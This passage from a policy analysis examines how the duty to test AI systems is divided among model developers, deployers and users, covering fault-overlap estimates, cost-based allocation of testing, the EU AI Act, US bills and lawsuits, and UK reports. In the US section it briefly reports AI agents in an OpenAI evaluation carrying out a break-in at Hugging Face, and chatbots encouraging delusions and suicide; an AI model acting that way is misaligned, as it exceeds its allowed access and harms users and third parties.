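Timing can also make the two lists dependent. If the developer fixes its 40 faults before release, users cannot find them, and the overlap falls to almost nothing however thorough the users are. Both sides therefore have to test the same version before anyone fixes it. Neither should see the other's list, because copying would raise the overlap.

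Someone also has to judge whether two reports describe the same fault. A developer might write "validates delusional beliefs" where a user writes "told my brother he was chosen". If the person comparing the lists missed five of the ten matches, the estimate would double to 240. False reports from users would also inflate it, because nothing on the developer's list would match them.

A third list, perhaps from outside evaluators, would let statisticians estimate some of the dependence between pairs of lists. They would still have to make an assumption about the faults missing from all three, and they could not test it with the data.

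No developer seems to have published a list of its own findings that researchers could match with a list from users. The closest work that Theodoro cites matched lists from different ways of auditing to judge how complete a language model's security audit was. The method was also used to count labelling errors found by several LLM judges, but the intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count.

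The lists would be useful even if nobody trusted the estimate of 120. In the example, users found 20 faults that the developer missed, and the developer found 30 that the users missed. Those counts show whether users find what the developer misses in that product, without assuming that the two groups find faults independently. Readers would also want to know how serious each fault was, since one that could kill someone matters more than many rude replies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed that a neutral third party collect and anonymise companies' private information about incidents under confidentiality agreements. The same body could match the two lists and publish the counts by severity, without revealing faults that the company had yet to fix.

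## How the duty to test could be divided, and how the law divides it

Most proposals would share the work of testing, but a workable division also has to specify which tests each party must run, who pays for them and who is responsible when a failure gets through. A few proposals are specific enough to compare, and some duties are already law.

### Dividing the work by what each party can see

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, sorts tests into three layers and uses misinformation as an example. In the capability layer, testers measure how often a system states falsehoods. In the human interaction layer, they study whether people who use the system come to believe those falsehoods. In the systemic impact layer, they look for effects that appear only when many people use the system, such as a loss of public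 trust.

The party best placed to test each layer takes the lead on it but shares responsibility with others. Model developers lead on capability, companies that build applications and public authorities lead on human interaction, and "broader public stakeholders" lead on systemic impact.

This matches the evidence from Bean's medical trial, where testing the models alone did not show how people would fare with them. The weakness is in the outer layer, because "broader public stakeholders" are not an organisation that anyone could fine for missing a test. DeepMind's researchers reviewed the safety tests that existed in 2023 and found that 85.6% measured capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Vague responsibility is probably only part of the reason so few tests covered systemic impact, because systemic effects are also harder to measure. Users have no layer of their own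 and appear in the scheme mainly as people to study.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) deal only with bias but give more detailed instructions. They divide the work between providers, who make a general-purpose model available to others, and deployers, who build it into something people use. A website that hosts other companies' models counts as a provider.

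They want providers to study how training decisions affect bias later, including which biases survive when a customer trains the model further. Providers should also try to break their own safeguards and disclose who uses their models. A provider that cannot afford the research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. They would not require providers to remove every bias, because a model that could not produce racist language might be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes.

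Deployers should disclose which social groups use the product, how it personalises answers and what people use it for, then test it with those facts in mind. Raman and colleagues classify tests by whether they happen before or after launch, use natural or artificial data, and involve insiders or outsiders, which gives eight combinations. For example, insiders run a benchmark on artificial data before launch, while incident reporting involves outsiders and natural data after launch. A developer can run the benchmark alone, but needs a bank's help to test on that bank's past applications.

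Some of this information is risky to collect. A list showing which users are gay or lack citizenship could be used to harm them, so Raman and colleagues would let companies limit such data to auditors and public agencies.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) give a more general rule in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary practices. An organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or ability to do something useful, or if it has substantially more than others in the chain. The first condition means that a hospital should still do whatever useful testing it can, even if its supplier is better at it.

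The profile is mainly for upstream developers, who train the largest models. Under the profile, they should use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, consider foreseeable misuse, and check for failures that could affect many products at once. They should then report the risks to downstream developers, who build products on the models. The profile is not meant to supply all the guidance that particular industries need, so a downstream developer of a loan chatbot would have to add its own tests.

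### When everyone is responsible

The main objection to sharing the duty is that each party may find it sensible to leave the testing to the others, so it may not get done.

Suppose a bank expects to lose $100,000 from a possible fault in its loan chatbot. A $30,000 test has a 50% chance of catching the fault, so it saves $50,000 on average and is worth running. But if the bank thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer has already found and fixed the fault, the expected loss falls to $40,000. The test would then save only $20,000, which is less than it costs, so the bank skips it. If the developer reasons the same way about the bank, neither tests and the fault reaches the applicants.

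When a product discriminates, outsiders often cannot tell whether the cause was the model, the deployer's changes or the way people used it. Raman and colleagues warn that providers and deployers may blame each other while the harm continues.

Naming who must do each test and making the parties tell each other what they have done would prevent much of this. If the developer gave the bank a list of its tests, and none covered loan advice, the bank's test would be worth $50,000 again. Banks should also tell the developer that they use its model, because a developer that knows it has 40 banks as users has a good reason to test for faults common to lending. Regulators and researchers could use the same information to find people who were turned away at several banks because of the same model.

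The list has to be specific. If the developer wrote only "we test for bias", the bank might assume that the developer had covered loans and test less than if it had been told nothing. Assigning a duty is also of little use if the party responsible cannot carry it out, as is true of many small product teams.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A common principle in the economics of law is to put the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Here, that cost includes testing, fixing what the tests find, and anything useful that people lose because of the fix. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

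If a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by Δ*p*, it is worth taking when:

*C* < Δ*p* × *H*

Several parties may be able to take worthwhile precautions. The party that prevents the most expected harm per dollar, (Δ*p* × *H*) / *C*, should usually act first. The others should then take their own precautions if these are still worth the cost.

In an example with invented figures, 2,000 products are built on a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. An attack would do $10 billion of harm. The developer spends $2 million on specialists and safeguards, which lowers the probability of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. That prevents $10 million of expected harm, or $5 for every dollar spent.

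If each product team hired specialists for $50,000, the total would be $100 million. An attacker could look for a team that had done the job badly, so the probability might fall by only 0.01 points. That would prevent $1 million of expected harm, or one cent for each dollar spent. Users would help even less, since the person who sees a dangerous answer may have wanted it. The duty to test should therefore fall on the developer. Product teams can still take some very cheap precautions. For example, a bank can block its chatbot from discussing viruses without taking away anything its customers need.

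Now suppose the bank's chatbot decides which loan applicants to refer to a loan officer. The bank's rules treat salaried and self-employed people with the same income alike, but the chatbot misreads the rules. The developer has never seen them, so it has almost no chance of finding the fault, however much it spends on testing.

The bank could find it by taking 400 past applications and writing each one twice, changing only whether the applicant is salaried or self-employed. Suppose the chatbot refers 248 of the salaried versions (62%) and 200 of the self-employed ones (50%). In 70 pairs it refers only the salaried version, and in 22 only the self-employed one. If employment made no difference, those last two counts should be about equal, and a gap this large (five standard errors) would almost never occur by chance.

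The self-employed rate is 81% of the salaried rate, so it would just pass a rule that one group's rate must be at least 80% of another's. The bank can still recognise the gap as a fault, because it knows that its own rules treat the two groups alike. Raman and colleagues decline to set a fixed target like the 80% rule for general-purpose AI.

The same chatbot might also do worse when applicants write in a regional dialect. If the model causes this, the developer can test for it once for every bank. Who has the duty to test should therefore depend on the kind of harm, and one product may involve several kinds.

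The party that tests need not bear the cost. The developer in the weapons example could recover its $2 million by charging each of the 2,000 product teams $1,000. Another party may be liable for the harm. A three-person company might be able to test its product more cheaply than anyone else but be unable to compensate people it injured, who would then need an insurer or a larger company to claim against.

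Regulators would find this rule harder to apply than the examples suggest. They would have to learn the real costs of testing from companies that want someone else to have the duty. The party that can test at the lowest cost can also change, for instance when a developer releases a free tool that lets small teams run a test they could not afford before.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to several parties. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. OpenAI can therefore be the provider of a model, while a company that builds a product on that model can be the provider of a system. The strictest rules for products cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and some AI built into products regulated by other EU safety laws.

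| Party | What it must test or monitor | From |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, including its testing | August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Also evaluate and attack the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Test it before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, then monitor it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
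| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system, keep logs, and report risks and incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Private user | Nothing | |

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out the duties of model providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires the provider of such a model to test it using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to document its adversarial testing.

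Deployers have no general duty to test under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists duties to monitor the system, have competent people oversee it and keep records. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only those under their control, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A bank whose supplier holds the logs may therefore have little to examine when a customer complains. The Act also requires banks to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use AI to judge creditworthiness. This might lead them to test the system, but they can complete the assessment without doing so.

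#### The new dates

The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

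Model providers did not get the same delay, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. So for now, the Act requires the developer of a very large model to test it, but does not require a bank to test the loan assessor it builds on that model. The bank may still have good reason to test it under banking and discrimination laws.

#### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that buys a general-purpose assistant to answer staff questions is a deployer. If it then uses the assistant to assess loan applicants, it becomes a provider and will have to test the resulting system.

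The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that it must provide technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is close to the information exchange that would have persuaded the bank in the earlier example to run its test.

The original provider owes no such help, however, if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms could be enough. A careful bank would then choose another supplier, but others might go ahead without the documents they needed. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on information and access. That rule covers suppliers of general-purpose models even when the models are free and open-source.

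Companies cannot settle their role just by naming it in a contract, because classification depends on the facts, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) explains. But the facts can be hard to classify, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

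Customers who retrain a model face a different threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a customer generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose a bank retrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens (pieces of words). Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

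6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19

The bank's retraining is below the threshold by a factor of about 55,000, yet it may have weakened the model's safeguards. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that such smaller changes comply. If the bank's product is high-risk, the rules for products will eventually settle this in part. If it is not, possibly no one has a duty to test the effects of the retraining.

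#### A ban that divides the duty

The July amendments also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by offering a system intended to make such images, or by offering one without reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

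A provider can hardly know whether its safeguards work without attacking them, so in practice the ban amounts to a duty to test. According to the amending regulation's introduction, the ban on sexual images of children should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report, so users' complaints can lead to action even though users have no duty to look for faults.

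Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts private users from the duties of deployers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but they can complain to a national authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A loan applicant who knows that AI was involved has a better chance of reporting a fault.

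### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers of the most powerful models, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it. When one releases a new model, it must summarise the results of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

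The law lets developers choose their own tests, though they can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The weapons example would qualify, but the loan chatbot would not, even if it wrongly turned away thousands of people. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which must also accept reports from the public.

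Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would leave to developers:

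- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

Approval before release would give developers a strong reason to test well, since a poor test could delay the product. But the regulator would review the model before most products built on it existed, so it could not also approve the bank's loan chatbot. Liability for a model's unintended actions would help people who never used the system, such as a company attacked by somebody else's AI agent, but would do less for a user who followed bad advice. Embedded evaluators could look for dangers during training,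 although most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

#### The state suits against OpenAI

States are also trying to hold OpenAI responsible in court. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on policy.

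California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, November 2026). METR's investigation established a good deal about what the agents did, but the courts must decide whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the other states' allegations are correct.

These cases may show what courts expect a developer to have tested, but they probably won't show much about the harder question of how to divide blame, because OpenAI filled every role in ChatGPT and ran the evaluation behind the break-in. A suit over FoloToy's teddy bear would raise that question, because the toy involved two companies.

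Lawsuits can also discourage testing. A company that finds a fault through testing can no longer argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and its test report may become evidence against it. Courts can reduce this problem by treating a failure to run an obvious test as negligence in itself. A company that skipped the test would then be at least as liable as one that found the fault and did nothing.

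### The United Kingdom

Britain has an official body, the AI Security Institute, that tests leading models, but no law makes developers cooperate with it. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The committee pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. It depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or that a company will act when the institute disagrees with the company's safety assessment.

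Several of the gaps concern testing. The government has no legal power to demand access to models, nobody has to verify companies' safety claims independently, and developers don't have to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The committee also wants powers to restrict or halt a model, mandatory incident reports, and better ways to assign liability and compensate people.

One of the committee's five suggested approaches is a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which is broader than a duty to run particular tests. Completing an official checklist would not be a defence for a developer that had ignored an obvious danger outside the list. But developers would be less sure what they had to do, and a regulator would often have to judge their efforts after somebody had been hurt. The committee thinks no single approach is enough, so it suggests that the duty might work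 alongside specific rules and rights for users.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, put more emphasis on the division between developers and deployers. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers. It argued that responsibility should belong to those best able to prevent harm, which is close to Calabresi's test. The report's 20 recommendations would require due diligence from developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

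The human rights committee goes too far when it describes deployers as generally badly placed to identify risks. The bank in the loan example was in the best position to find the fault, and an employer that uses AI to pick workers for discipline can see which workers the AI picks. The committee is more convincing about power, because a deployer may be able to find a fault in the model but have no way to make the developer fix it.

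Both reports make recommendations to the government, but neither creates a duty. People harmed by AI in Britain still have to rely on existing laws that the human rights committee called "patchy and confused". Many of these people do not know that AI affected them.

### What contracts pass down the chain

Contracts often determine who pays before a court or regulator gets involved. A developer can forbid certain uses, require its customers to test their products, and limit what it will owe them if something goes wrong. OpenAI, for instance, used its rules on minors to cut off FoloToy's access.

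Such terms are reasonable when the customer can do the testing, as a toymaker can. They are less reasonable when the developer withholds information or access that the customer needs, for example by changing the model without notice or restricting benchmarking.

Users have even less room to negotiate than small companies do. In its December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI told people to check answers for accuracy before relying on them, with human review where appropriate. The terms generally limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

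Terms like these treat the user as the person who can most easily prevent the harm. That may be true for a programmer who can run a piece of code before using it, but most patients would need a doctor to check the answer. Developers can add a warning with almost no effort, but the warning does not make checking easy or effective for the user.

The law sometimes overrides such terms. The EU's product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to that person, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. The companies can still agree between themselves who will bear the cost. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but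 not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient hurt by a defective chatbot might have a claim under it. The self-employed applicant turned away by the bank's chatbot would need to rely on another law.
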